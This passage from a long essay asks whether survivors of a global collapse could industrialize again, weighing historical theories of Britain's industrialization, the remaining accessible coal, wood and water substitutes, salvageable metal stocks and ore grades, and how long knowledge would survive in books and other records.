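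Rome is a weaker example. Its population, trade, coal production and demand for consumer goods all grew between the first century BCE and the first century CE. The best-known record of its output is the lead pollution from its mines and smelters, which drifted as far as the Arctic and settled in the ice. According to Popular Archaeology's *Atmospheric lead pollution in the Roman era*, emissions rose sharply around 15 BCE and stayed high until about 165 CE, and Europe did not exceed them until early in the second millennium. The Debrief's *How Lead Pollution During Ancient Rome's Glory Days Shockingly Lowered IQ* puts the total at over 500,000 metric tons in about two centuries, or some 2,500 a year.

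The decline began at about the time of a great plague, so bad luck may have played a part, but lead is a better guide to silver mining than to the economy as a whole. Oddo, Traverso and Verboven found that summer temperatures, the output of silver coins and war together explain about a quarter of the yearly variation. *Lead pollution and the Roman economy* reports that most historians accept some growth from trade and the spread of cities, while production remained mostly agricultural. Such growth comes from people specializing and exchanging more. It can make a society much richer, but it slows once markets stop expanding unless people also keep finding better ways to make things.

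### Why Britain?

Historians disagree about what Britain had that the others lacked. Rodriguez describes one camp that thinks a growing market of people with money to spend was enough, a second that adds abundant natural resources, and a third that also requires the right institutions and culture. The more conditions a theory requires, the rarer industry should be. But a society recovering from a collapse would have some of Britain's advantages in excess and lack others entirely.

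Colonies and overseas trade gave Britain raw materials and customers. A commenter on MichaelA's post says that American colonies produced more than 80% of the world's silver in the three centuries before the Industrial Revolution. But much of that silver went to Spain, and Broadberry and Zhai estimate that Spanish incomes stagnated from 1300 to 1800, so colonies alone can't have been enough to start an industrial revolution. Survivors would have no empire, but abandoned farmland and the contents of empty cities could supply many of the raw materials. Customers would be harder to replace, because a factory needs thousands of buyers within reach, and a small, scattered population with few ships or usable roads might not provide them.

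Other historians emphasize institutions, such as secure property and a government that lets new industries displace old ones. Rodriguez cites the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who argues that the British government backed factory owners against the workers replaced by machines, while the French government backed the workers. Stable institutions would also help explain why, as Broadberry and Zhai report, incomes in northwestern Europe pulled ahead by falling less often and less severely in bad times rather than by growing faster in good ones. Survivors would find it hard to avoid such declines, since a bad harvest or a raid can undo years of progress in a small community. Rodriguez expects many laws and customs to outlast the machines, as Roman ones did, but she calls this very speculative.

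The most hopeful explanation for Britain's industrialization is that it had a culture of practical science, with enough educated people who believed in experiment and expected useful inventions to pay. Broadberry and Zhai find that innovation, broadly defined, accounted for almost all of the growth in British incomes from the 1690s to the 1830s. Survivors could skip much of the inventing. Jehn gives the example of the wheelbarrow, which Europeans could have built long before they thought of it. Survivors who had seen a wheelbarrow, or a rusting steam engine in a museum, would already have the idea. They would still need enough spare food to support people who spent their days trying to make the engine work.

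The last main theory combines high wages with cheap energy. British workers were expensive and British coal was cheap, so it paid to build machines that burned coal and saved labor. Some historians trace the high wages to the Black Death. Broadberry and Zhai describe how English clothmakers responded to the shortage of workers by adopting water-powered fulling mills, which pound woolen cloth to thicken it, and moving to fast rivers in the west of England, beyond the reach of the town guilds. The economic historian Gregory Clark, however, finds that the gains from the plague were gone within a century. Broadberry and Zhai find that Britain and the Netherlands stayed richer as their populations recovered, but Italy did not. Since the plague struck all three, scarce labor can't be the whole explanation.

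A global collapse would make labor far scarcer than the Black Death did. If nine tenths of humanity died, each survivor would have ten times as much land on average, and any machine that saved work would be valuable. High wages would encourage people to build machines, but this incentive would fade as the population grew back. People would also need a source of energy to run the machines. A steam engine is worth building only where its fuel costs less than the workers it replaces, as it did in Britain, where coal lay close to the surface.

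## Is there enough accessible energy left to industrialize again?

If civilization collapsed soon, survivors would probably have enough coal to industrialize again, though much of it would be hard to reach. Britain mined roughly 2 billion tonnes between 1700 and 1850, and hundreds of times that amount remains worldwide. The world now uses close to 9 billion tonnes a year, according to the International Energy Agency, so it burns as much in about three months as Britain mined in those 150 years. It is less clear how much of the remaining coal people could reach with picks and horses, or whether enough would be left after a later collapse, once modern machines had mined most of it.

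### Heat first, then engines

Early industry burned most of its fuel for heat. Dartnell (2015) observes in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, that people notice fossil fuels mainly in cars and power stations and overlook the furnaces and kilns that make metal, glass, concrete and fertilizer.

Iron ore is largely iron combined with oxygen. In a blast furnace, burning carbon raises the temperature to around 1,500°C and produces carbon monoxide, which removes the oxygen from the ore. Electricity can't simply replace the carbon, partly because the carbon is needed for this reaction as well as for heat. Limestone turns into quicklime, the basis of mortar and cement, at about 900°C. Bricks harden at similar temperatures, and glassmaking requires higher ones. According to Guarnieri's *A Lesson from Past Energy Crises* (2016), firing a Roman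 brick properly took a kilogram of wood, and a single kiln could burn 2,600 tonnes a year.

For thousands of years the main fuel was wood. Many Europeans grew it by coppicing: cutting a tree such as ash or willow near the ground, letting it resprout from the stump, and harvesting the new stems every few years. Coppicing expanded in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, as growing populations and new glass, iron, tile and lime works strained the wood supply (Low-tech Magazine, 2020). England was already short of wood in the seventeenth century, when it imported wood from Scandinavia, the Baltic and North America and turned increasingly to coal.

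Ironmakers couldn't easily switch to coal. Guarnieri describes attempts in Liège, England and Arles between about 1190 and 1345 that produced brittle iron, partly because coal contains sulfur. Chinese ironmakers were using coal successfully by the eleventh century. In England, Abraham Darby succeeded in 1709 by using coke, which is coal baked to drive off its impurities.

Coal mining gave rise to the steam engine. Early miners dug shallow pits and lifted the coal out in baskets, according to Building the World, a University of Massachusetts Boston blog. Deeper pits flooded. By the late seventeenth century some English coal mines went down 120 meters, and draining one with horse-driven pumps could take 500 horses, which was too expensive for so cheap a fuel. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to do the pumping. It wasted about 99% of the energy in its coal, so it was practical only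 beside a mine, where there was always coal too poor to sell. Better drainage let miners dig more coal, which gave people a reason to build better engines.

Coal could support this because a small area holds so much energy. One hectare of a seam a meter thick contains about 13,000 tonnes. Dartnell estimates that a hectare of coppice supplies as much energy in a year as five to ten tonnes of coal, so it would take well over a thousand years to supply as much energy as the hectare of seam. Miners can also extract coal as fast as they can bring it to the surface, without waiting for trees to regrow.

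For a society trying to industrialize again, the total amount of fossil fuel in the ground matters much less than the amount of accessible coal, meaning coal near enough to the surface to dig with simple tools and early machines. John Halstead's report *Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022) notes that some researchers assume fossil fuels still contain 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes of carbon, mostly as coal, while estimates of the recoverable part run from 1 to 3 trillion. Even those lower estimates assume modern machinery, and people with only ponies and rope could not mine a rich seam 800 meters down. They would also need the coal to be close to where they lived or beside water, since carting coal ten miles overland in eighteenth-century Britain could double its price.

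### Dartnell's world without coal

Dartnell's essay is the best-known pessimistic treatment of energy after a collapse. He asks whether a society without coal or oil could industrialize, and considers heat a harder problem than electricity. People could attach generators to windmills and waterwheels to power trams, trains and machines. But for the white heat of a furnace, he sees "few good options but to burn stuff", which without fossil fuels means burning wood.

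Coppicing couldn't meet Britain's needs because a growing population needs more wood and more food, and the two compete for land. Dartnell also doubts that a society without cheap fuel would get to test wasteful prototypes like Newcomen's steam engine. His answer to whether industry is possible without fossil fuels is "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". He thinks the most likely places are parts of Scandinavia or Canada, with fast rivers for electricity and large forests for heat. Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, adds in its summary of his essay that this combination of hydropower and wood would work only for a fairly small population.

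However, Dartnell was assuming in his essay that survivors would have no coal. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that plenty remains for people to dig from open pits, a lot of it close to the surface in countries such as China and Russia. For the essay, he had imagined a collapse 100 or 200 years from now, or survivors who lived too far from an open-cast mine to walk there. His view and the optimists' therefore conflict much less than they appear to. MacAskill, who expects humanity to recover from most collapses, makes an exception for a world that has used up its fossil fuels, and he recommended Dartnell's essay on that point.

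*Irrecoverable collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and treats the easy fossil fuels as already gone. That is a fair description of oil. Dartnell thinks survivors would struggle to get much oil beyond what was left in the tanks of refineries and depots. But Britain had been industrializing for about a century before anyone drilled commercially for oil, so a lack of it would be more likely to change the course of a second industrial revolution than to prevent one.

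### Could survivors dig the coal that is left?

Rodriguez uses one mine to argue that enough accessible energy remains. In 2018 the North Antelope Rochelle Mine in Wyoming, the largest coal mine in the world, produced about 100 million tons, which she says was double Britain's output in 1850. She argues that people could get at the coal without particularly advanced technology because it is a surface mine.

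The comparison slightly overstates the mine's relative output. Britain's first official count, for 1854, came to about 65 million tons, and Wyoming coal contains roughly a quarter less energy per ton than typical British coal. The mine's 2018 output therefore held about as much energy as all the coal Britain mined in a year in the mid-1850s. Output has since fallen to 66 million tons a year, according to Halstead (2022) in *Should we buy coal mines?*, which would be about two thirds of Britain's 1854 output by energy. Wyoming coal doesn't make good coke, so survivors could burn it in boilers and kilns but would need charcoal or other coal for blast furnaces.

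A single surface mine can rival an industrializing country's coal output, but its coal isn't necessarily near the surface. Surface miners strip away everything above the coal instead of tunneling to it, and the coal can lie tens of meters down. The seam at North Antelope Rochelle is unusually thick, around 20 meters, so the mine gets a lot of coal for each meter of rock it removes. It removes that rock with explosives and some of the largest digging machines ever built. A crew with shovels might have to dig a pit as deep as a 20-story building is tall before reaching any coal.

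Mining coal by hand looks practical at the shallow edges of coalfields, where seams rise to the surface, but not in the middle of a modern pit. Suppose each tonne of coal lies under three cubic meters of soil and soft rock, and a laborer can dig and cart away five cubic meters a day. Uncovering a tonne would take a little over half a day, and breaking up and loading the coal might take as long again. A tonne of good coal gives as much heat as nearly two tonnes of dry firewood, which would take at least as much work to fell and cut by hand. Firewood would be less work if there were ten cubic meters to remove per tonne of coal, if the rock were hard, or if the climb out of the pit were long.

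Survivors could start with abandoned pits, where the last crew would have left a face of coal exposed, but these would be dangerous and often wet. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *A Contaminated Future* reports that the sides of open-cast pits can slide decades after mining ends, and that operators in Germany's Ruhr have to keep pumping water from disused underground mines. When the power failed, the deep mines would flood, and survivors would need pumps at least as good as Newcomen's to reopen even the upper levels.

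Macmillan writes in a textbook chapter that 60% of the world's coal mines are underground and that many remaining seams are too thin to work by hand. Yet miners in Meghalaya, in northeastern India, still work thin seams by crawling into narrow tunnels with picks, despite a 2014 ban. India also digs most of its coal from open pits, often in districts with many small farmers. A survivor there would be much better placed than one in England, where earlier miners largely worked out the shallow seams.

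How much coal will be left depends on when the collapse comes. Building the World cites an industry estimate that coal will last another 133 years at current rates, which implies a little over a trillion tonnes. A commenter on Halstead's post guesses that people will eventually leave 5% of the mineable coal in the ground. That would be more than 50 billion tonnes, at least 25 times what Britain mined between 1700 and 1850. But companies dig the cheapest coal first, so the last 5% would mostly be in the deepest, thinnest and most remote seams. A collapse in the next few decades would leave far better coal than one in the 2150s, and a second collapse would leave less than the first.

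MacAskill has suggested buying a coal mine to keep some coal in reserve, which would also prevent carbon emissions. Halstead spent about 50 hours researching the idea and talked to more than ten experts. He estimated that a 20-year lease on the North Antelope Rochelle mine would cost more than $6 billion, including cleanup and lost royalties, and found that US law requires companies that lease federal coal to mine it or lose the lease. The commenter who guessed 5% estimated that keeping an extra 1% of the world's coal in the ground would cost about $500 billion, and thought that even doubling the fossil fuels left would reduce the risk of a failed recovery by only about a twentieth. He thought spending on clean energy seemed a cheaper way to leave coal unburned.

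Others would rather store coal above ground. *The Case for a Strategic U.S. Coal Reserve for Climate and Catastrophes* proposes a national reserve, and one of Halstead's readers suggested a stockpile near water. A stockpile would remove the need to dig, but coal left in the open loses some of its heating value and can catch fire on its own.

### How much woodland would replace the coal?

Rodriguez's comparison implies that Britain mined about 50 million tonnes of coal in 1850. Good coal contains about 27 billion joules per tonne, so the total was

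50 × 10^6 tonnes × 27 × 10^9 joules = 1.35 × 10^18 joules.

Air-dried wood contains about 15 billion joules per tonne, so replacing the coal would have taken 90 million tonnes of wood a year. The land needed depends on how much wood a hectare can supply year after year, and estimates of that yield differ widely.

| Source of the yield | Wood per hectare per year | Area needed | Compared with Great Britain |
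|---|---|---|---|
| Roman iron industry, from Guarnieri's figures | 1.3 tonnes | 710,000 km² | 3.1 times |
| Ordinary broadleaf woodland | 3 tonnes | 300,000 km² | 1.3 times |
| Dartnell's lower figure | 10 tonnes | 90,000 km² | 0.4 times |

Dartnell gives four to five tonnes an acre for broadleaf trees in a climate like Britain's, and says that willow or miscanthus, a tall grass, could yield four times as much. Both figures look high, because British willow plantations usually produce around 10 dry tonnes per hectare and ordinary broadleaf woodland produces much less than half of that. Guarnieri's Roman figure is very low, perhaps because it covers forests that nobody managed for fuel. The middle row is the most realistic for a large area, and it would have required woodland covering all of Britain plus another 70,000 square kilometers.

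Wood would not have had to replace every tonne of coal, since households burned a large share of the coal to keep warm. But ironmakers would have had to turn their wood into charcoal first, and traditional charcoal making loses more than half of the wood's energy.

Depopulation would change the result more than either of these adjustments. Britain had about 21 million people in 1850 and has more than 65 million now. If nine tenths of today's population died, the 6.6 million survivors could use as much energy per person as the Britons of 1850 by managing about two fifths of the island as ordinary woodland, which would leave plenty of room for farms. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dartnell agreed that abandoned fields would return to forest within a decade or two without anyone planting them. But he expected survivors to run short of land once the population grew back, as Britain had by Elizabethan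 times. At 1% growth a year, the population would double about every 70 years, so wood would be plentiful for perhaps a century or two. The survivors would need to find coal or learn to do without it in that time.

### Substitutes for coal

Charcoal is the best replacement for coal in the furnace because it supplies both the heat and the carbon that ironmaking requires. Rodriguez notes that it burns hotter than coal and pollutes less, and that its use declined because coal was easier to get. Brazil still makes several million tonnes of iron with charcoal each year, much of it from plantation eucalyptus. Guarnieri's figures for Rome imply 29 tonnes of wood per tonne of iron, while a good Brazilian furnace needs around three. Survivors who knew how to build the better furnace could make almost ten times as much iron from the same forest. Charcoal crumbles under a heavy load, which limits furnace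 height, so they would need many small ironworks spread through the woods instead of a few huge ones.

Water power is the proven substitute for the steam engine. In 1800 British waterwheels supplied about three times as much power as British steam engines, and steam didn't catch up until around 1830. The first cotton factories ran on rivers. With a generator, survivors could send the power to a town some distance away, which eighteenth-century mill owners couldn't do. But rivers run low in dry summers, and the best sites are limited. The Roman Empire had many watermills, but according to Guarnieri they provided less than 1% of its mechanical energy.

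Wind is available in more places but is less reliable. Rodriguez cites researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. She puts an average European's total energy use at 40,000, so one windmill per person would be roughly enough in theory. Wind is much less practical as a source of heat. The windmill's yearly output equals the energy in less than seven tonnes of coal, and matching the energy from Britain's coal in 1850 would take about 7.5 million windmills. Survivors would do better to use wind for pumping, grinding and electric motors, and to save their fuel for kilns.

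Electricity can produce furnace heat, though not as cheaply. In Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit*, the physicist Tom Murphy argues that a heating coil hot enough to melt steel would melt too, and that electric arcs can heat only small volumes. He admits that this may be oversimplified, and he is wrong about arcs, which modern steelworks use to melt more than a hundred tonnes of scrap at a time. Early in the twentieth century, Swedish ironmakers also smelted ore with hydroelectric heat, using charcoal mainly to remove the oxygen. This method needs much less wood and is close to what Dartnell proposes for Scandinavia.

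As Murphy says, every large dam, wind turbine and solar panel so far has depended on fossil fuels for most of the energy used to make it. But builders used fossil fuels because they were the cheapest option, so we can't infer from this whether they could have used other energy sources instead. Murphy concludes that nobody really knows what is possible without fossil fuels.

Survivors could run vehicles on wood gas. Wood heated with too little air to burn completely gives off carbon monoxide and hydrogen, and an ordinary gasoline engine can run on the mixture after some modification. Many Europeans drove this way during the fuel shortages of the world wars. About three kilograms of wood replace a liter of gasoline, so a car that used 800 liters a year would need 2.4 tonnes of wood, most of a year's growth on a hectare of ordinary woodland. Wood gas could therefore fuel tractors and ambulances,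 but not widespread car use. Rodriguez similarly argues that ethanol and methanol would take an immense amount of land for each car.

Salvaged generators would be useful almost at once. Rodriguez reports that civilians made floating generators out of car alternators and other scrap during the Bosnian war. The world has more than a billion vehicles, so survivors wouldn't soon run out of alternators, though bearings wear out and insulation decays. People who had repaired and rewound alternators for a generation would probably know enough to build new ones. The materials are mainly iron and copper wire, and making a magnet spin inside a coil doesn't take high precision.

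Solar panels would be equally welcome but much harder to replace. Many of those now on roofs would still give useful power after 30 years, although the electronics attached to them tend to fail sooner. New panels require extremely pure silicon, and Dartnell says that making it takes essentially the same technology as making computer chips. He couldn't convince himself that a society might skip coal and go straight to solar panels, because it would need an advanced industry, and the energy to run it, before it could make the first one. When his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked about cruder panels made with less pure silicon, Dartnell suspected that the lower purity would reduce output too much for them to be worth making.

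Mirrors are a simpler way to use the sun. A society that could make glass and apply a reflective coating could focus sunlight to boil water and drive a steam turbine. In his essay, Dartnell doubts that mirrors could easily reach blast-furnace temperatures. They also work well only in sunny places, but dry, sunny regions often have little wood for charcoal, so mirrors might be most useful there.

### Did Britain need coal?

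The historian E. A. Wrigley thought no society could have industrialized fully without coal. Before coal, he argued, nearly all heat and motion came from plants, as food for people, fodder for animals or wood for fires, so land limited the size of the economy. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), Wrigley estimated that replacing England's coal with wood would have required woodland covering 13% of the country in 1750, 35% in 1800 and 150% in 1850. On these figures, England could have begun industrializing with wood but couldn't have continued for a century.

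Gregory Clark and David Jacks reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (2007), using the prices of coal and firewood and the rents that mine operators paid to landowners. They found that coal had not become much cheaper to dig, as it should have if better mining methods had caused the boom. They also found that output rose mainly because people wanted more coal, and that miners could have expanded production in the same way at any time before 1760. Because the rents were small, they judged that owning coal reserves had added almost nothing to English incomes.

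Low rents could also mean that coal was plentiful. A landowner can't charge much for a seam if all the neighbors have one, even when the whole economy depends on coal. The stronger version of Clark and Jacks's argument is that Britain could have bought fuel from abroad, such as Baltic timber. Survivors of a global collapse might have nobody to buy from, and Wrigley's limit on land would then fully apply to them.

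In *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke tested coal's importance on a larger scale. They compared the growth of European cities near coalfields with that of cities farther away, before and after coal-using technology became available. People may have looked harder for coal near growing cities, so the economists also used distance to Carboniferous rocks, which often contain coal and formed about 300 million years ago, so city growth could not have affected their location. Being near coal began to make a large difference from about 1800, and they estimate that it explains at least 60% of the growth in European city populations between 1750 and 1900.

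That is good evidence that coal determined where industry grew, but weaker evidence about whether Europe would have industrialized without coal, because some of the people who moved to Essen or Manchester would have moved to a city on a fast river instead. The nineteenth-century United States comes closer to a test. It had huge forests, many good rivers and few people for its size. Wood fueled most of its early locomotives and steamboats, and supplied more of its energy than coal did until the 1880s. By then Americans had built a railroad across the continent, although their newest steelworks already ran on coke.

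## Are metals and other minerals still within reach?

Survivors would have far more iron, copper and aluminum above ground than any early industrial society used, but mining new copper would be much harder. Hoyle's 1953 warning that the known deposits of many metals would last about fifty years has not come true. *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (Philibert and Arndt, 2025) reports that the world's copper reserves tripled between 1995 and 2023, from 325 million tonnes to about a billion, while mines more than doubled their yearly output. But reserves include only what companies can mine with current technology at current prices, so people who had lost that technology could not mine most of the billion tonnes.

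### Falling ore grades

An ore's grade is the percentage of the desired metal in it. Iron and aluminum are common in the Earth's crust, and their ores are typically 20 to 60% metal. Copper ores contain around 1%, and gold ores only a few parts per million.

Philibert and Arndt put the average grade of copper ore at 1.7% in 1930, 1.3% in 1970, 0.7% in 2010 and 0.58% now. The mining consultancy AME gives a similar figure of 0.56% for 2023. At a grade of 1%, miners have to dig, crush and process 100 kilograms of rock for each kilogram of copper, according to *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025). At today's grade, they have to process about 170 kilograms. Better machines have so far made up for the poorer ore, and the energy needed to produce a tonne of copper barely changed between 1930 (70 billion joules) and 2010 (69 billion). Survivors of a collapse would have to mine the poorer ore without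 those machines.

A recovering society couldn't smelt modern copper ore directly in a simple furnace. A furnace has to melt all the rock that goes in with the metal, and some of the metal stays behind in the molten waste, or slag. Cornish miners in the early nineteenth century sold ore that averaged roughly 8% copper after sorting by hand. Slag from old copper smelters often contains 0.5 to 1% copper, about as much as the ore that companies now mine, so a simple furnace would get almost nothing out of modern ore. Modern producers first grind the ore to powder and float the copper minerals out of it, which gives a concentrate of 20 to 30% copper. Engineers developed that process only around 1900, and the grinding takes heavy machinery.

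Simple methods can still produce copper. Acidic water trickling through copper ore or old mine waste dissolves some of the copper, which comes out as a sludge if the water then runs over scrap iron. Song China produced copper this way in the eleventh century. Some richer ore also remains near the surface. In parts of the copper belt that runs from Congo into Zambia, weathering has turned the upper ore into green and blue minerals that are easy to recognize and smelt. Small-scale miners, many of them working with hand tools, still produce 15 to 20% of metals such as gold and cobalt, according to Philibert and Arndt. Survivors might therefore manage to mine copper in Zambia, but not in Poland, where the big copper mines are more than a kilometer deep.

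Iron is much less of a problem. *Global stagnation and regional variations in steel recycling* (Watari, Fishman and colleagues, 2025) traced the iron flowing through the 30 largest steel-producing countries. Its figures for 2019 imply about 2.4 tonnes of crude ore for each tonne of iron, or a grade of just over 40%. Miners are turning to poorer ores that must be enriched before smelting, and early furnaces wasted so much iron that they needed rich ore. But iron is so widespread that many deposits too small to interest a mining company could supply a village furnace for generations.

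### The metal above ground

A commenter called taw on the forum LessWrong argues that a "New Rome" could get its iron and copper by digging in the nearest dump. The quantities support this, although most of the metal is in buildings and machines, not dumps.

Wang, Ryberg and colleagues estimate in *Efficiency stagnation in global steel production* (2021) that the world made about 45 billion tonnes of steel from 1900 to 2015 and still had 25 billion in use in 2015, 16 billion of it in buildings. The stock has grown a lot since. New products in 2025 contained 209 kilograms of steel per person, or about 1.7 billion tonnes in total, according to the World Steel Association's *World Steel in Figures 2026*. Watari and colleagues found that 2.8 times as much steel entered use in 2019 as left it, so nearly two thirds of each year's steel adds to the stock. At that rate, the world had around 35 billion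 tonnes in use by the end of 2025.

For copper, the International Copper Association's *New Dynamic Model Provides Global Copper Stock-and-Flow Landscape* (2017) gives 441 million tonnes in use in 2015. The International Copper Association's *Stocks and Flows* shows about 9.5 million tonnes more entering use than leaving it in 2020, which would bring the stock to roughly 540 million by 2025. The International Aluminium Institute's *Facts About Aluminium* gives 1.2 billion tonnes of aluminum in use in 2021. Dividing these totals among the survivors of a world of 8 billion people gives:

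| Metal | In use | Per person today | Per survivor if 90% die | Per survivor if 99% die | Melting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 35 billion tonnes | 4.4 tonnes | 44 tonnes | 440 tonnes | about 1,500°C |
| Aluminum | 1.2 billion tonnes | 150 kg | 1.5 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 660°C |
| Copper | 540 million tonnes | 68 kg | 680 kg | 6.8 tonnes | 1,085°C |

Landfills and other waste would add to this. About 400 million tonnes of the aluminum ever made is no longer in use, going by the aluminum institute's figures. The copper association says that two thirds of the copper produced in the past century is still in use. The other third is around 270 million tonnes, though some of that is now dust or thinly spread through other metals.

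Forty-four tonnes of steel would last a survivor about 210 years at today's rate of use per person, even without recycling. An early industrial society would use much less. Britain made a little over 2 million tonnes of iron in 1850, and at that rate it would take about 16,000 years to match the steel now in use worldwide.

The steel is unevenly distributed. Countries that industrialized early have 11 to 16 tonnes per person, and the poorest countries, where many of the subsistence farmers live, have a small fraction of that. Much of the steel in buildings is also inside concrete, and survivors would have to break it out with sledgehammers. But even excluding buildings, the vehicles, machines, bridges and other products in use in 2015 contained 9 billion tonnes, or 11 tonnes for each of 800 million survivors. A later collapse would leave more scrap but less of the best coal and ore. Jiang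 (2025), in *China and Global Steel Demand Forecast Through 2050*, expects 71 billion tonnes of steel in use by 2050.

### Rust, mixed alloys and heat

Bare steel left outdoors in a mild climate loses perhaps a fortieth of a millimeter a year to rust from each exposed side, more near the sea and much less in a desert. A car panel 0.8 millimeters thick would rust through about 16 years after its paint and zinc failed, while a girder 10 millimeters thick would last around 200. Copper loses only about a thousandth of a millimeter a year. A thin layer of oxide protects aluminum, although salt water pits it.

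The short published lifetimes for metals tell us little about how long abandoned metal would last, because they describe a working economy. Charpentier Poncelet, Helbig and colleagues (2022), in *Losses and lifetimes of metals in the economy*, modeled what happens to one year's output of 61 metals. On average, iron and the metals alloyed with it stay in use for 150 years, and the group that includes copper and aluminum for 50. Only about 5% of the iron remains in use after 500 years. Most of the metal is lost because people throw things away. For iron and its alloying metals, 85% of the losses happen in waste management and recycling, and only about 2% happen during use, including losses to corrosion. The model also counts everything in a landfill as lost, although survivors could dig some of it up. On the other hand, abandoned structures such as bridges would corrode faster because nobody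 would be repainting them.

Modern recycling also mixes metals. A single steel can contain up to 20 elements, according to *The Physics of Sustainability*, and Watari and colleagues note that steelmakers put little recycled steel into sheet because of contamination. The best-known contaminant is copper from wiring, which is hard to remove once it has melted into the steel. Too much copper makes hot steel crack under the rollers. Contaminated steel would be a nuisance for someone building a modern car, but it matters much less to a blacksmith, who can take a scrapyard apart by hand, keep the rails separate from the wiring, and judge a piece of steel by hammering it.

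The blacksmith also doesn't need to melt the steel, which is soft enough to forge at around 1,000°C. A charcoal fire with bellows can easily reach that temperature. The same fire can melt copper, as smiths have done for thousands of years, and aluminum needs much less heat. Rodriguez cites a machinist who built an entire metalworking shop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, as other people have done since.

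The advantage of scrap over ore is greatest for aluminum. Making a tonne takes 186 billion joules from ore but only 8.3 billion from recycled metal, according to the aluminum institute. Making it from ore takes a great deal of electricity, which is why nobody produced it on a large scale before the late 1880s. Survivors who couldn't generate electricity could still melt scrap aluminum and cast it into pots, pulleys and engine parts.

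### After 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years

After a century, most thin steel outdoors would be gone. Rodriguez expects houses to stand for only a few decades and skyscrapers for less than a century, which would leave much of the remaining steel in wet rubble. Thick girders, rails and engine blocks would still be usable, along with nearly all the copper and aluminum. Even if half the steel had rusted away, 800 million people would have about 22 tonnes of what remained each.

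After a thousand years, people would find steel mainly where something had protected it. Roman soldiers who abandoned the fort of Inchtuthil in Scotland in the 80s CE buried more than 750,000 iron nails. When archaeologists dug them up in about 1960, the outer nails had rusted into a crust that kept many of the inner ones in good condition. Rodriguez thinks that some iron and steel objects could last for thousands of years, and reinforced concrete for several hundred. Rust would also be useful because it is around 60% iron, as rich as good ore, but people would have to smelt it with charcoal, whereas they could reheat and hammer intact metal. Thick pieces of copper would survive.

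After 10,000 years very little steel would remain as metal. Some of the copper would have turned into malachite, a green mineral that early smelters used as ore. The danger by then would be that the copper was too widely scattered. If all the copper now in use were mixed evenly into a layer of rubble one meter deep, under cities covering a million square kilometers, the rubble would contain about 0.04% copper, less than a tenth of the grade of today's ore. In reality the copper would be in clumps, such as the remains of a substation or a cable store, and people would depend on finding them. Over such a long time, Hoyle's one-chance argument begins to look plausible for copper. It still wouldn't apply to iron, because people could also mine natural ore.

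Scarce copper probably wouldn't prevent a second industrial revolution, since mills, steam engines and railways are mostly iron, but it would slow the spread of electricity. Aluminum can replace copper in many cables (Philibert and Arndt give its conductivity as 61% of copper's, at a third of the weight), but after 10,000 years people might have to make the aluminum from ore, which requires electricity.

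### Phosphorus, sulfur, rubber and rare elements

Scrap can't supply everything. taw makes an exception for phosphorus, which every crop needs and no other element can replace. Much of the phosphorus farmers spread on fields washes away. Rodriguez suggests that survivors start with manure, composted human waste and crushed bones, then relearn enough geology to mine phosphate rock, which she thinks would last at least several centuries. The largest deposits are in Morocco and Western Sahara, so most of the world would need ships to get any. But British farmers fed an industrializing country for decades before they had mineral phosphate, and a small population could limit its farming to the best land. A shortage would limit harvests, and therefore how many people could leave farming, which would slow recovery but not block it.

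Survivors would treat bone or phosphate rock with sulfuric acid to make it easier for plants to absorb. Manufacturers also use the acid to make batteries, explosives, detergents and many other products. Early makers of the acid got their sulfur from volcanic deposits, but Rodriguez reports that people have already dug up most of the easily accessible ones. She suggests using pyrite, or fool's gold, instead. It is a common iron-sulfur mineral that gives off sulfurous gas when roasted. She thinks turning the gas into acid would take a well-developed understanding of organic chemistry.

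Losing the volcanic sulfur deposits would probably cause only a small delay, because sulfuric acid can also be made from pyrite or smelter gas. British manufacturers began switching to pyrite after a monopoly in Sicily drove up the price of sulfur in 1838. They fed the gas from burning pyrite into lead-lined chambers with steam and nitrogen oxides, and this chamber process was already about ninety years old. Copper smelting also gives off sulfurous gas, and the IEA's *Copper prices have hit record highs, but smelters face mounting strategic pressures* (2026) lists sulfuric acid among the by-products that smelters sell.

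Natural rubber comes from trees that grow in only a few parts of the tropics, so survivors elsewhere would depend on trade, as Rodriguez says. They would also have to relearn vulcanization, heating the rubber with sulfur to make it tough. Britain had steam engines, factories and its first railways before Charles Goodyear discovered the process in 1839. Its engineers used leather belts, iron wheels, and seals of greased hemp instead. Rubber becomes important later, for hoses, the insulation on electrical wires, and tires, without which trucks would be much less useful than trains.

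Computer chips and other electronics need small amounts of many rare elements, and these are the hardest to salvage. Charpentier Poncelet and colleagues found that specialty metals stay in use for 12 years on average and that none of a year's output would remain in use after a century. More than 95% of the losses of gallium and germanium happen during production, before the metal reaches a product. The rare earths, used in strong magnets, are not very rare. Philibert and Arndt say rare-earth ores have grades similar to those of copper ores.

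This would matter to a society trying to make chips, but not to one building its first steam engines or telephones. Chips would also require silicon with impurities below one part per billion. By then people could probably run large mines again, and they would need to, because some elements are mostly by-products of mining others. Most of the world's selenium and tellurium, for example, comes from copper ore. A society that had been getting its copper from scrap would not have these by-products, so it would have to start mining poor ores even while it still had plenty of copper.

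## Would the necessary knowledge survive?

Survivors would probably still have books that explain most of modern science, but they would lose many of the skills needed to turn science into working products. Knowledge of how to make things exists in written records, objects that someone can take apart and copy, and people who have done the work. A cheap paperback may last a century and a cast-iron lathe several centuries, but a steelworker's skill is lost when the steelworker dies unless someone else has been trained. Rodriguez expects recovery to become much harder once everyone who ran the old systems has died.

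### Books, film and disks

With nobody looking after them, records in cool, dry storage last roughly this long:

| Record | Approximate lifetime | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Acidic wood-pulp paper, used in most books from about 1850 to the 1980s | 50 to 150 years before it crumbles | Light |
| Acid-free or rag paper | Several hundred years | Light |
| Good microfilm | Up to about 500 years | Light and a strong lens |
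| Hard disks and magnetic tape | 10 to 30 years | A drive, a computer and electricity |
| Flash memory without power | A few years to a few decades | A computer and electricity |

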